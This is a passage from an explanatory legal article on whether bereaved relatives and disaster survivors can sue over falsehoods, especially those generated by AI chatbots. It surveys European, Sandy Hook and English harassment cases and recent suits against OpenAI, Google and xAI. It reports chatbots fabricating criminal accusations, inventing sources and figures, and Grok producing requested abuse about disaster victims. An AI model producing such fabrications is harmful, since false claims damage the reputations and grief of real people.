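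Nearly two years later, in *MAC TV s.r.o. v. Slovakia* (2017), the court considered a television commentary broadcast two days after the Polish president Lech Kaczyński died in a plane crash. The commentator criticised Kaczyński's politics and ended by saying that he did not pity the Poles but envied them. Slovakia's broadcasting regulator fined the station €5,000 for violating the president's dignity. The court held that the fine breached freedom of expression because the commentary, read as a whole, attacked Kaczyński's politics and did not celebrate his death. It also noted that the regulator had acted on its own initiative, without a complaint from the family. The judges said they didn't need to decide whether protecting a dead person's reputation is a legitimate reason to restrict speech. McCully (2017), in *Case Law Strasbourg MAC TV v Slovakia*, found this unsatisfying.

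The most useful judgment for relatives is probably *M.L. v. Slovakia* (2021). Three tabloids had written about a dead priest who had convictions for sexual offences, including against children, and speculated that he had killed himself because of them. Slovak courts dismissed his mother's claim. The convictions were real, but the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of her rights because the Slovak courts had not properly weighed the unverified and intrusive material against the newspapers' freedom. *ECtHR judgment may have significant consequences for domestic libel and privacy law*, a note from the London barristers' chambers 5RB, quotes the court's view that her son's reputation was "part and parcel" of her own private life and identity. If a convicted offender's mother has that protection, Keller's daughter should have at least as much, as the relative of an innocent passenger.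 The judgment also applies to Britain and Ireland, which have both signed the European Convention on Human Rights, but it doesn't require them to let anyone sue on behalf of the dead.

Overall, the cases favour relatives who complain about specific false claims soon after a private person's death. They give much less support to descendants of political leaders and to officials who act when no family has complained.

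Survivors defamed as a group may be unable to claim compensation if the group is too large, a problem the European Court of Human Rights considered in *Lewit v. Austria* (2019). In 2015 the right-wing magazine *Aula* described prisoners freed from the Mauthausen concentration camp as mass murderers and a plague on the country. It repeated the words in 2016, after prosecutors had dropped an investigation. Aba Lewit, a Holocaust survivor who had been held there, and nine others sought compensation over the second article. An Austrian court refused because the Allies had freed about 20,000 prisoners, and it thought members of a group larger than about fifty generally couldn't claim. Lewit's lawyers answered that only a handful were still alive, so readers could easily connect the accusation with him.

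The Strasbourg judges found a violation because the Austrian courts had never properly examined that argument, and awarded Lewit €5,000. They didn't rule that a survivor who belongs to a large group can always sue. The Council of Europe's *Austria* reports that in January 2021 the Attorney General's office asked the Austrian Supreme Court to review the case. In separate civil proceedings over the 2015 article, that court had already accepted that eight former Mauthausen prisoners, and the daughter of another who had died, were sufficiently affected to seek an order against the magazine. Those proceedings ended when *Aula* agreed to retract the claims.

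Lewit used a provision of the Austrian Media Act that doesn't require proof of fault, which would suit claims over machine output. But the provision applies to the owner of a medium, and an Austrian court would have to decide whether a chatbot company is one. Hillsborough survivors would also struggle to use Lewit's main argument against a post about "the fans", since thousands of those fans are still alive. The Austrian civil ruling would help them more, because the seriousness of the accusation and its link to a particular event seem to have mattered more in that case than the size of the group.

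### One falsehood in eight countries

The table shows how these rules would apply to the coach crash if the local court had jurisdiction and the company were responsible for the chatbot's answers. The company would probably dispute both points.

| Country | Who could act for Anna Keller | Would lack of intent defeat the claim? | What they could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Her husband or daughter | Yes for a prosecution, no for a civil order | An order to stop, if the claim grossly distorts her life |
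| France | Her husband, heirs or universal legatee | Yes | At most a right of reply |
| Poland | Relatives who were close to her | No for a correction or apology | A correction or apology, and money if the company was at fault |
| Portugal | Her husband, daughter and a range of other relatives | Yes for a prosecution, no for civil measures | Court measures to stop or reduce the harm |
| Italy | Close relatives | Yes for a prosecution, probably no for civil damages | Damages, if the company was careless |
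| Japan | Relatives or descendants | Yes for a prosecution, no for a civil claim | Damages for their own hurt feelings, if the company was careless |
| India | Family or near relatives | Yes | Nothing |
| China | Her husband, daughter or parents | No | An order to stop and an apology, and damages if the company was careless |

The legal position changes if a person spreads the accusation. A user who posts the chatbot's answer despite knowing that the brakes failed could commit an offence in Germany, Italy, Portugal or Japan. In France and India, prosecutors would also have to prove that the user meant to hurt the family.

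The legal position might also change once the company knows about the falsehood. If Keller's daughter sends it the accident report and the chatbot still blames her mother a month later, a German or Italian prosecutor could argue that whoever handled the complaint accepted that the false claim would continue, which can count as intent in both countries. That would be hard to prove against an employee who had tried and failed to fix the problem. In a civil claim based on carelessness, the daughter's complaint would be valuable evidence, because the company could no longer say it had no reason to check.

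A family that wins may still have trouble enforcing the judgment, since many of the largest AI companies are American. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts must refuse to enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign court protected speech as fully as American law does, or the defendant would also have lost in an American court. No American state would normally let Keller's daughter sue over a lie about her mother, so she could probably collect a Polish or Japanese award only from the company's assets outside the United States.

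## What can relatives and survivors claim in their own name?

In common-law countries, relatives and survivors can sue over a falsehood about a disaster if it accuses them too, if somebody used it to torment them, or if repeating it amounts to harassment. Some families have won very large sums from people who spent years promoting hoax theories. A single false answer from a chatbot, however, would fail most of the same legal tests, often because nobody meant to hurt anyone. The family has a stronger case if the company knows about the error and lets it continue.

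### Lies about the dead that accuse the living

Relatives can't sue for libel on behalf of the dead, but they can sue if they are accused too. If a chatbot blames Anna Keller for the coach crash, her husband has no claim in London or New York. If it adds that he had drugged her that morning, he can sue over that accusation.

Relatives can bring a claim over an accusation that is only implied, as parents of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School have done. James Fetzer, an editor of a book called *Nobody Died at Sandy Hook*, wrote that six-year-old Noah Pozner's death certificate was a fake. Noah's father, Leonard, had posted the certificate online to prove that his son had lived and died, so Fetzer's statement implied that Leonard had published a forgery. In *Leonard Pozner v. James Fetzer* (2021), the Wisconsin Court of Appeals upheld a jury's award of $450,000.

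Fetzer argued that his statements were true, because if the shooting was a hoax then any death certificate from it must be false. The trial judge found no genuine dispute about the facts, so the jury decided only the damages. Pozner didn't have to prove carelessness, because Wisconsin requires that only in suits against news media. Fetzer argued on appeal that he belonged to the media, but the argument failed. If someone sued in Wisconsin over a chatbot's answer, the court would have to decide whether an AI company counts as news media.

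Alex Jones, the founder of the Infowars website, was vaguer than Fetzer. In a broadcast in April 2017, he said he believed that children had died at Sandy Hook, but also that CNN had faked the background of an interview with Noah's mother, Veronique De La Rosa. In *Jones v. Pozner* (2019), the Texas Court of Appeals considered the broadcast's "gist", meaning what a person of ordinary intelligence would take from the whole of it. It held that Jones had implied that the parents colluded in a hoax, and it refused to dismiss their case. Because the parents were private individuals, they needed to prove only negligence. The court also let the parents of another murdered boy, Jesse Lewis, continue their claims in *Jones v. Lewis* (2019) and *Jones v. Heslin* (2020). Infowars had disputed his father's account of holding the dead child.

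The "gist" rule is useful against chatbots because their answers are often hedged. For example, "Some researchers question whether his injuries were real" asserts little if read literally, but an ordinary reader could still take it as an accusation of fraud.

### The judgments against Alex Jones

The largest award came from Connecticut, where close relatives of eight of the dead and a first responder who had appeared in news coverage sued Jones. They claimed for defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and false light, an American privacy claim over publicity that gives a highly offensive false impression of someone. They testified about death threats and harassment from people who believed the hoax story. In October 2022 a jury awarded them $965 million in compensation. The judge added about $322 million for legal fees, $1.5 million in costs, and $150 million under a state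 law on unfair trade practices.

The Connecticut Court of Appeals, in *Lafferty v. Jones* (2024), removed the $150 million and upheld the rest. It held that lying about the shooting was not itself trade, even though Jones's motive was to sell products. That reasoning may be less helpful to a company that sells access to a chatbot, because the chatbot's answers are its product. By the court's figures, Jones still owes about $1.29 billion, although news reports usually say $1.25 billion.

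A Texas jury awarded Jesse's parents, Neil Heslin and Scarlett Lewis, $4.1 million in compensation and $45.2 million in punitive damages (Texas Public Radio, 2022). On 21 August 2026 an appeal court kept the compensation but cut the punitive damages to $1.5 million (PBS News, *Court slashes $50M judgment against Alex Jones*, 2026). Texas caps punitive damages, and the trial judge had wrongly let the parents amend their claim after the verdict to avoid the cap (Casady, *Trial Court's Post-Verdict Error Triggers Major Reduction in Damages for Alex Jones*, 2026).

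The families had still not collected anything by then, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Alex Jones' Texas court win* (2026). Jones filed for bankruptcy in 2022. In 2025, the US Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal against the Connecticut judgment, but he has continued to fight in other courts. He took Infowars off the air in April 2026. The satirical website The Onion wants to license the name, but his appeals have put that deal on hold.

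The Jones cases led to large awards, but they are fairly weak precedents because judges in both Connecticut and Texas held Jones liable by default. The Connecticut judge did so to punish him for withholding documents and breaking an order that protected confidential information, and the families there then had to prove only their damages. No jury in either state decided whether Jones had been careless or whether his words referred to each claimant. An AI company that handed over its documents could contest both points. Fetzer's case involved far less money, but it is a better guide because the court ruled on the evidence.

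### Survivors accused as a group

An accusation against a group refers to a particular survivor if a reasonable reader would understand it that way. In *Knupffer v London Express Newspaper* (1944), a newspaper had accused a Russian émigré movement of being ready to collaborate with Hitler. The movement had thousands of members abroad but only 24 in Britain. The head of the British branch sued, and the House of Lords rejected his claim because the article didn't refer to him.

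Courts have no fixed limit on the size of the group, though American lawyers often use 25 as a rough guide. *Neiman-Marcus v. Lait* (1952) concerned a book that made sexual allegations about the staff of a Dallas department store. A federal court let 15 of the store's 25 salesmen sue but dismissed claims by 30 of its 382 saleswomen because that group was too large. Courts sometimes allow claims by members of larger groups. In 2017 a federal appeal court allowed claims by former members of a University of Virginia fraternity after *Rolling Stone* published a false story of a gang rape at its house, although the fraternity had 53 members at the time.

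If eight people had survived the coach crash and a chatbot wrote that "the survivors" robbed the dead, each of the eight would probably have a claim. The Hillsborough survivors are probably too numerous to sue over a statement about "the fans", and English courts don't have to follow Austria's more flexible approach to the Mauthausen prisoners. A Hillsborough survivor would have a stronger claim if the accusation was about a small number of people at a particular gate, or appeared beside a photograph in which friends could recognise him. The wounded man from Bondi would have no difficulty showing that Grok's reply referred to him, since it was about a picture of his face.

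### Intentional infliction of emotional distress

American law also allows claims for severe distress, even if the claimant's reputation has not suffered. In New York, the claimant must prove extreme and outrageous conduct, severe emotional distress, and a causal link between them. The claimant must also prove that the defendant intended to cause such distress or disregarded a substantial probability of causing it.

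The closest case to a chatbot's false claim about somebody's dead child is probably Joel and Mary Rich's. Their son Seth, who was 27 and worked for the Democratic National Committee, was shot dead in Washington in July 2016. The police blamed a botched robbery. Conspiracy theorists claimed he was killed for leaking the party's emails to WikiLeaks, and his parents publicly asked people to stop spreading such theories.

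According to the parents' complaint, Fox News commentator Ed Butowsky befriended them and offered to pay for a private investigator, Rod Wheeler. Butowsky told Wheeler to play down his links to Fox. Butowsky and a Fox reporter, Malia Zimmerman, then told Wheeler that an FBI source had confirmed the WikiLeaks theory. Zimmerman's article presented Wheeler as an investigator hired by the family whose findings supported the theory. The parents asked for a retraction two days after publication, and Fox retracted the article five days later. At least two videos repeating the story were still online in September 2019.

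A trial judge dismissed the parents' case against Fox News, reasoning that acts that were not outrageous enough individually could not become so together. The Second Circuit reversed in *Rich v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2019), holding that the acts could together amount to a malicious campaign. It also held that conduct can become outrageous when the defendant knows the claimants are especially vulnerable, as grieving parents are. The parents didn't have to prove that anyone wanted to hurt them, because recklessness was enough.

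Fox also argued that the parents were really suing over the defamation of their dead son. The judges replied that if Seth had survived in a coma, he could have sued over the damage to his reputation and his parents could still have sued over their own treatment. They added that the words didn't have to be about the parents. New York courts had first allowed such claims by relatives of people whose bodies had been mishandled, and those wrongs weren't about the relatives either. Fox settled the case in November 2020, so no jury tested the allegations.

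Much of the Riches' claim rested on how Butowsky, Zimmerman and Wheeler had dealt with them. The Second Circuit referred to speech and conduct "specifically targeted at Joel and Mary". The Riches would have had a much weaker claim against a stranger who wrote the same article about Seth without contacting them.

The First Amendment also limits these claims. Members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a US Marine killed in Iraq, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". A jury awarded his father, Albert, $10.9 million, which the trial judge reduced to $5 million. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that he could recover nothing, because the protesters had spoken about matters of public concern, peacefully and on public land. A jury couldn't punish them just for expressing views it found outrageous.

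The cause of a disaster is also a matter of public concern, so an AI company would certainly cite *Snyder*. But the signs in that case mostly expressed opinions, while a statement that a particular dead man caused a crash is a claim of fact. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that even a public figure can recover for distress if the defendant made a false statement of fact with actual malice. The Riches relied on that rule. It helps less with abuse that users asked for, such as Grok's "vulgar" football posts, because the company could argue that readers understood them as crude jokes. The preacher Jerry Falwell lost his case because no reasonable reader would have believed *Hustler*'s parody of him.

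England has a narrower version of this claim. In *Rhodes v OPO* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that recklessness is not enough and that the defendant must have directed the words or conduct at the claimant. The claimant must also have suffered physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness, so grief and anger alone don't qualify.

### Harassment and personal data in England

The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 serves English claimants better. Martin Hibbert and his daughter Eve sued Richard Hall under it. Hall, a self-described independent journalist, claimed that the state had staged the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing and that Martin and Eve were "crisis actors". The bomb killed 22 people, paralysed Martin from the waist down and left Eve with brain damage. Hall published four videos, a film and a book between 2018 and 2020, repeated the story in about a dozen shows a year, and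 went to Eve's home and secretly filmed her.

The claimant must show a course of conduct, generally at least two incidents, that amounts to harassment. The conduct must be oppressive and serious enough to be a crime. The defendant must also have known, or ought to have known, that it was harassment. The High Court's *Hibbert v Hall Press Summary* (2024) explains that leaving the videos, film and book available counted as part of the course of conduct. The judge accepted that Hall did not know he was harassing the Hibberts, but held that a reasonable person with the same information would have known. She called his behaviour "a negligent, indeed reckless, abuse of media freedom" and rejected his defences that he was investigating a crime and had acted reasonably.

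In November 2024 she awarded Martin and Eve £22,500 each and ordered Hall to pay most of their legal costs. The damages were far smaller than the Connecticut award, but the Hibberts had proved their case in full. Suing for harassment also gave them more time, because English claimants normally have six years to bring that claim but only one year from first publication to sue for libel. The Hibberts began their case in 2023.

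The Hibberts also alleged that Hall had processed their personal data unlawfully, and he relied on journalism in his defence, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The High Court didn't finally decide that claim and expressed concern about how the Hibberts had presented it. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Harassment of terrorism victims* (2024), a blog post by a data protection specialist, suggested that the claim probably added nothing. A data protection claim could be more useful against an AI company that had made a single error, because it doesn't require a course of conduct. But British data protection law covers only living people, so the Hibberts could use it but Keller's husband couldn't use it for her.

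Relatives can sometimes claim over harassment aimed at someone else. In *Levi v Bates* (2015), the Court of Appeal allowed a wife to claim over attacks on her husband in a football club's match programmes, because the attacks were foreseeably likely to alarm or distress her directly. Her husband was alive, however, and no English court seems to have decided whether relatives can claim when the target is dead. An AI company would argue that nobody can harass a dead person.

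A company can also be responsible for harassment through an automated system. Lisa Ferguson had left British Gas for another supplier, but its computers kept sending her bills and threats of legal action for months, despite her complaints. British Gas argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. In *Ferguson v British Gas Trading* (2009), the Court of Appeal rejected that argument because people had programmed the system, and it let her claim continue. An AI company would reply that nobody programmed its model to produce a particular sentence. That does distinguish the model from a billing system, but it is a much less convincing excuse once the company has received several complaints about the same sentence.

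### Images of the dead

American courts have also recognised that relatives have a privacy interest in images of a family member's death. In *National Archives v. Favish* (2004), a lawyer asked the government for photographs of the body of Vincent Foster, a White House lawyer who died in 1993. Official investigations had concluded that Foster killed himself, but the man requesting the photographs suspected a cover-up. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the family's privacy was a valid reason to withhold the photographs under the Freedom of Information Act. It also held that a requester who alleges official misconduct in such a case must produce evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe it might have happened.

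*Favish* allows a government to refuse a request, but it doesn't give families a right to sue. Later cases have gone further:

- In 2010 a California appeal court let the family of Nikki Catsouras, an 18-year-old who died in a car crash, sue over photographs of her body that highway patrol employees had emailed to others. Strangers had spread the pictures online and sent them to the family. The case settled for about $2.4 million.
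- In *Marsh v. County of San Diego* (2012), a federal appeal court held that a mother had a constitutional right to control images of her dead son's body. She still lost her claim for damages, because the right was not clearly established when a prosecutor copied an autopsy photograph.
- In 2022 a jury awarded about $30 million in total to Vanessa Bryant and another bereaved relative. Los Angeles County employees had taken and shared photographs of victims of the helicopter crash that killed her husband, the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and their daughter.

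European human rights law offers some similar protection. In *Hachette Filipacchi Associés v. France* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights upheld an order requiring *Paris Match* to print a statement that it had published a photograph of a murdered official's body lying in the street without his family's consent.

All of these images were real, so it is unclear whether the cases would help relatives challenge a fake. A fabricated picture of a crash victim's body reveals nothing private, because the scene never existed. But courts protected these families largely because the images caused them pain, and a convincing fake could hurt just as much. The American cases also concerned public authorities, and the constitutional right in *Marsh* does not apply against a private AI company. Relatives would have to rely on state privacy law, which normally requires the image to reach the public.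 None of these cases helps relatives challenge a false written statement about the dead.

### A private answer and a post seen by millions

Except in the last row, the table assumes that the output names a living survivor or relative. All rows assume that the AI company is legally responsible for the output, but courts have only begun to decide whether it is.

| Claim | Answer shown to one user | Post seen by millions | After the company ignores a complaint |
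|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Possible, but harm is hard to prove | Strong if the words point to the claimant | Easier to prove negligence, and perhaps actual malice |
| Intentional infliction (US) | Fails without intent or recklessness | Same problem, and *Snyder* may protect the speech | Recklessness is arguable, but targeting is doubtful |
| Harassment (England) | One answer is not a course of conduct | Possible if the post stays up or the system repeats it | Probably the best claim |
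| Death images (US) | Too little publicity | Possible in some states, but untested for fakes | Better evidence of fault |

In both England and the United States, a statement can be defamatory even if it reaches only one person other than its subject. English claimants must also show serious harm, which would be difficult if the only reader was a stranger but might be possible if the reader was an employer who then withdrew a job offer. In the United States, if the statement involves a matter of public concern, a private claimant who proves only carelessness must also prove actual injury. Many people will never find out that a chatbot accused them in someone else's private conversation.

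The only user who sees a false answer might be a relative. If a mother tells a chatbot that her son died in a crowd crush and asks what happened, it may falsely say that he started it. She can't sue for defamation, because the accusation is about him. The answer does reach her directly, and her message showed that she was vulnerable. But probably no employee read it, and a court would have to decide whether information in a conversation counts as the company's knowledge. If it doesn't, nobody disregarded the likelihood that the answer would hurt her.

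Lack of intent is much less of a problem in defamation. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper invented a disreputable churchwarden called Artemus Jones. A real barrister of that name sued and won, although the publisher said it had never heard of him. English law still doesn't generally require proof that a publisher meant to refer to the claimant. American claimants must prove some fault, but carelessness can be enough. A false light claim usually requires proof that the publisher knew the portrayal was false or was reckless about whether it was, so an unexplained error would not be enough.

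Sometimes a user intends the abuse, as with Grok's Hillsborough post. A survivor identified in such a post could try to sue the user as well as the company. But anonymous users are hard to trace, and few users could pay much in damages.

A complaint can help to prove actual malice or harassment as well as carelessness. Suppose the Bondi survivor sends a company hospital records, the prompt and the false reply, and a month later the chatbot still says that he staged his wounds. If the employees responsible knew that the accusation was probably false and did nothing, that could support a finding of actual malice. In England, harassment would be a serious possibility under *Ferguson* and the "ought to know" test if the replies continued, though he would still have to show that they were oppressive.

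The company has a better defence if it tried to correct the falsehood and failed. It can delete a post in seconds, but a model may repeat a falsehood when someone words the question differently. A court would therefore need to know what the company did after the complaint, as well as whether the falsehood came back. Even a company that did nothing would have a good defence against a claim like the Riches', because ignoring a family is different from targeting it.

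## What have courts decided about false statements made by AI?

All the leading cases about false statements made by AI concern living people or companies. German courts have ordered xAI and Google to stop repeating particular falsehoods. In the United States, OpenAI won the best-known case, but a judge in Delaware has allowed a similar claim against Google to continue. None of these rulings comes from an appeal court, so other judges are free to disagree with them.

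### The American cases

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT warned him that it couldn't open his link and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began. When Riehl kept asking, it generated a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement or Walters. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

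Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes the result partly to OpenAI's warnings and partly to Riehl's admission that he didn't believe the output. The judge also held that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and had no damages to recover. Any one of these findings would have been enough to defeat his claim.

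Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft over the Bing summary that merged him with a convicted man of nearly the same name. In October 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent the case to private arbitration under Microsoft's user agreement, without ruling on defamation. A survivor or relative who has an account with an AI company could also be sent to arbitration if they sue it.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In a settlement that August, he dropped the case and agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. This case also left no ruling for other courts to follow.

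Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. Google moved the case to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked the court to send it back to state court, according to Lambert in *Defamation in the AI Age*. The case could become a better test than *Walters* because Wolf River says it lost customers who believed the accusation.

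Starbuck's second case has gone further than his first. He sued Google for $15 million in October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. His complaint lists 22 outputs from August to October of that year, including claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and had shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of these claims is true.

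Starbuck relies on his complaints about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and on two letters to Google's legal department in the summer of 2025, to show that Google had notice of the problem before the 22 outputs appeared. He isn't asking for damages over what Bard produced, although Google said when he sued that most of the issues involved Bard and that it had dealt with them in 2023. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also describes the case as one about Bard.

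On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss Starbuck's defamation claim in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, Delaware judges must assume that a claimant's factual allegations are true and ask only whether the claim could possibly succeed. The ruling lets Starbuck demand documents and question witnesses before a court decides whether Google defamed him.

### Two German orders and an English claim

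In August 2025, Grok's account on X replied to a German user with a list of organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a German association that runs political campaigns, with a note that much of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

On 23 September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI over a claim about Campact in a post that was still online (LG Hamburg, 2025). The court did not hold an oral hearing. Because the claim damaged Campact's reputation, xAI had to produce evidence for it. The company had an opportunity to respond but offered no evidence, so the court treated the claim as false. xAI risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaches the order.

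The other German case began when someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes", stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. It had confused the publisher and one of its subsidiaries with unrelated businesses. Its main source, a law firm's warning about one of those businesses, didn't mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

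The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days later a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the Overview began to warn readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

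On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims (LG München I, 2026). Google argued that the offending text had already disappeared. The court replied that the algorithm might generate it again and that Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty. The publishers lost on two points. One was the Overview's statement that a debt collection agency was their partner. This wasn't damaging enough for Google to have to prove it true, and the publishers had not proved it false. The other was a claim that the Overview didn't contain. Google said in June that it planned to appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

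On 3 June 2026 the Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI in the English High Court over sexualised images and a video of her that users had made with Grok. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the claim as the first high-profile British test of whether a developer is directly liable for what its tool generates. Asato is suing for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, not for defamation. A ruling that xAI is responsible even though users wrote the prompts could still help survivors who appear in fake images.

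### Whose statement is an AI output?

Before chatbots, courts often treated search engines as helping people find statements rather than making them. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), the English High Court held that Google hadn't published the short extracts in its search results, because software had taken them automatically from other people's pages. Australia's highest court held in *Google v Defteros* (2022) that Google did not publish a newspaper article by linking to it. German law gives search engines similar protection by treating them as indirect interferers, which normally have to act only after somebody reports an obvious violation. *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) contrasts this category with the direct liability in the Munich case.

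LG München I held that an AI Overview is different because it is a new text. Google's system had written it in its own words and structure, and had made connections that none of the linked pages made. Google had introduced the system, offered it to the public and controlled its algorithms. The court also thought that Google could check an Overview against its source pages without contacting the people who wrote them.

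Google's position would also have left nobody responsible for a damaging error that took some research to disprove. Google would have had to act only on obvious violations, and the publishers couldn't sue the law firm whose article the Overview cited, because the firm had never accused them of anything. This argument applies well to disasters. Showing that a passenger did not cause a crash may require reading a long accident report, and the witnesses whose accounts the AI system garbled may have said nothing wrong.

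The Munich court applied the same reasoning to some claims that may have come from customer reviews, such as that the publisher didn't answer its telephone, because Google's system had turned the reviews into statements of its own. On this reasoning, when an AI system rewrites an old lie, the result can be a new statement by the company, so xAI couldn't escape responsibility for Grok's Hillsborough post by pointing out that the police had made the accusation first.

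LG Hamburg reached a similar conclusion more briefly, holding that xAI, as the operator of Grok's account, had adopted the statements by presenting them there. But German courts have not settled the matter. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes the Munich judgment and a Berlin court's decision only days later as illustrating an emerging debate. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the protections for search engines and hosting services apply only in a limited way, if at all, once people would understand an output as the provider's own statement.

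In both German cases, one company built the AI system and offered it to the public. If a newspaper adds another company's model to its website, the court's reasons no longer all support holding the same company responsible. The newspaper chose to offer the chatbot, but the developer has more control over its algorithms, so a claimant would probably sue both.

Courts have considered similar arguments outside defamation. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whose grandmother had died, because the airline's chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, an argument the tribunal called remarkable. In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court was more sympathetic to a developer whose chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and promised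 him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that the promise was not the company's own, and that the company was liable only if it had been at fault.

The American cases haven't settled who makes the statements in an AI's output. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion against Starbuck, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't have to decide the issue. In England, Inforrm considers the identity of the publisher one of the most difficult questions in this area. The High Court's reasoning about search extracts helps AI companies to the extent that nobody at the company chose the words, but it helps them less when the words appear on no other website.

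### Who read it, and did they believe it?

A claimant can easily prove that somebody else received the statement when it appears in a public post, such as Grok's reply about Campact. This is harder when chatbots answer people in private, because the company holds the records and the claimant usually sees only the answers to their own questions.

Starbuck tried to solve this problem by asking the AI system, which reportedly generated a response that 2,843,917 people had received false statements about him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this output after calling so many others false. The objection is fair, because a chatbot can invent a number as easily as a criminal record. Adams allowed the claim because it was at least possible that the system tracked its users. Starbuck also said that his children and colleagues had received the statements and that two strangers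 had asked him about them. His lawyer acknowledged that identifying the strangers could become a problem later in the case.

A more important dispute is whether readers who know that chatbots make mistakes can take an output as fact. The Georgia judge held that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not. Walters had argued that such a rule would let anyone avoid liability by adding a disclaimer. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that his lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits a story may not be true but tells it anyway.

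The comparison is good because courts don't usually excuse a newspaper that prints a damaging rumour with a warning that it may be wrong. But the ruling depended on more than a general disclaimer. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and it had told him that it couldn't read the document he wanted summarised. Someone who asks who caused a coach crash and gets a confident answer has had no such specific warning. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that nearly all such cases would fail if a general disclaimer were enough.

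The German courts gave warnings much less weight:

- LG Hamburg thought that users would give Grok's statements particular factual weight, because Grok itself described them as based on facts.
- LG München I compared an AI Overview to a newspaper headline that makes a complete claim. A publisher is liable for such a headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The Overview contained no indication that it might be unreliable, and links to sources did not make up for that.

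Google's lawyers argued in Munich that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court observed that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link. This seems right, and any company that advertises a chatbot as a source of answers would have difficulty arguing in court that nobody should have believed it.

Adams did not decide what legal effect Google's warnings had, because she had no evidence of what they said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. She also noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as damaging. Walters might therefore have got further in Delaware, although he would still have had to prove fault.

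Disclaimers are even less useful when a chatbot's replies spread through public posts and screenshots. The chatbot's website may show a warning under the text box, but someone who comes across a reply on X may not have seen it. The Bondi survivor's accusers shared Grok's reply as confirmation that his wounds were fake, which suggests that at least some people took it as fact.

### Fault

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent things. The Georgia judge rejected this argument. She reasoned that if knowledge of possible mistakes were enough, a developer would be liable for every error, no matter how careful it had been, which would be strict liability. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he had none.

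OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts against hallucination as industry-leading, and Walters didn't call anyone to contradict him. The negligence ruling therefore resulted partly from how Walters ran his case. Another claimant could call an expert to explain what other developers do, or show that a low-cost check would have caught the error. According to Eric Goldman's blog, comparing OpenAI with its industry may also favour it, because a company of that size largely sets the industry's standards.

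Both Walters and Starbuck are public figures, so they also have to prove actual malice. Walters could show only that OpenAI knew its model made mistakes in general. Starbuck's case is stronger because he says the falsehoods continued after he told Google about them. Adams accepted that this could support a finding of actual malice. She also noted that Google's AI had allegedly fabricated its sources, and that courts have treated fabrication as evidence of malice.

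Starbuck still has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Google argued that letters to its lawyers didn't show what its engineers knew. The judge replied that the lawyers might be among the people responsible, since managing an AI system is a team effort. Neither side had given the letters to the court, so she didn't know exactly what was in them. They will be much weaker evidence if they contain only a general complaint.

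Starbuck also relies on a supposed confession from Google's AI of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. The judge would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that an AI system could inspect its own design and report on it accurately. The confession is the weakest part of Starbuck's case because it is generated text, and Google says manipulative prompts produced it. Internal documents would be far better evidence, and he can now ask for them.

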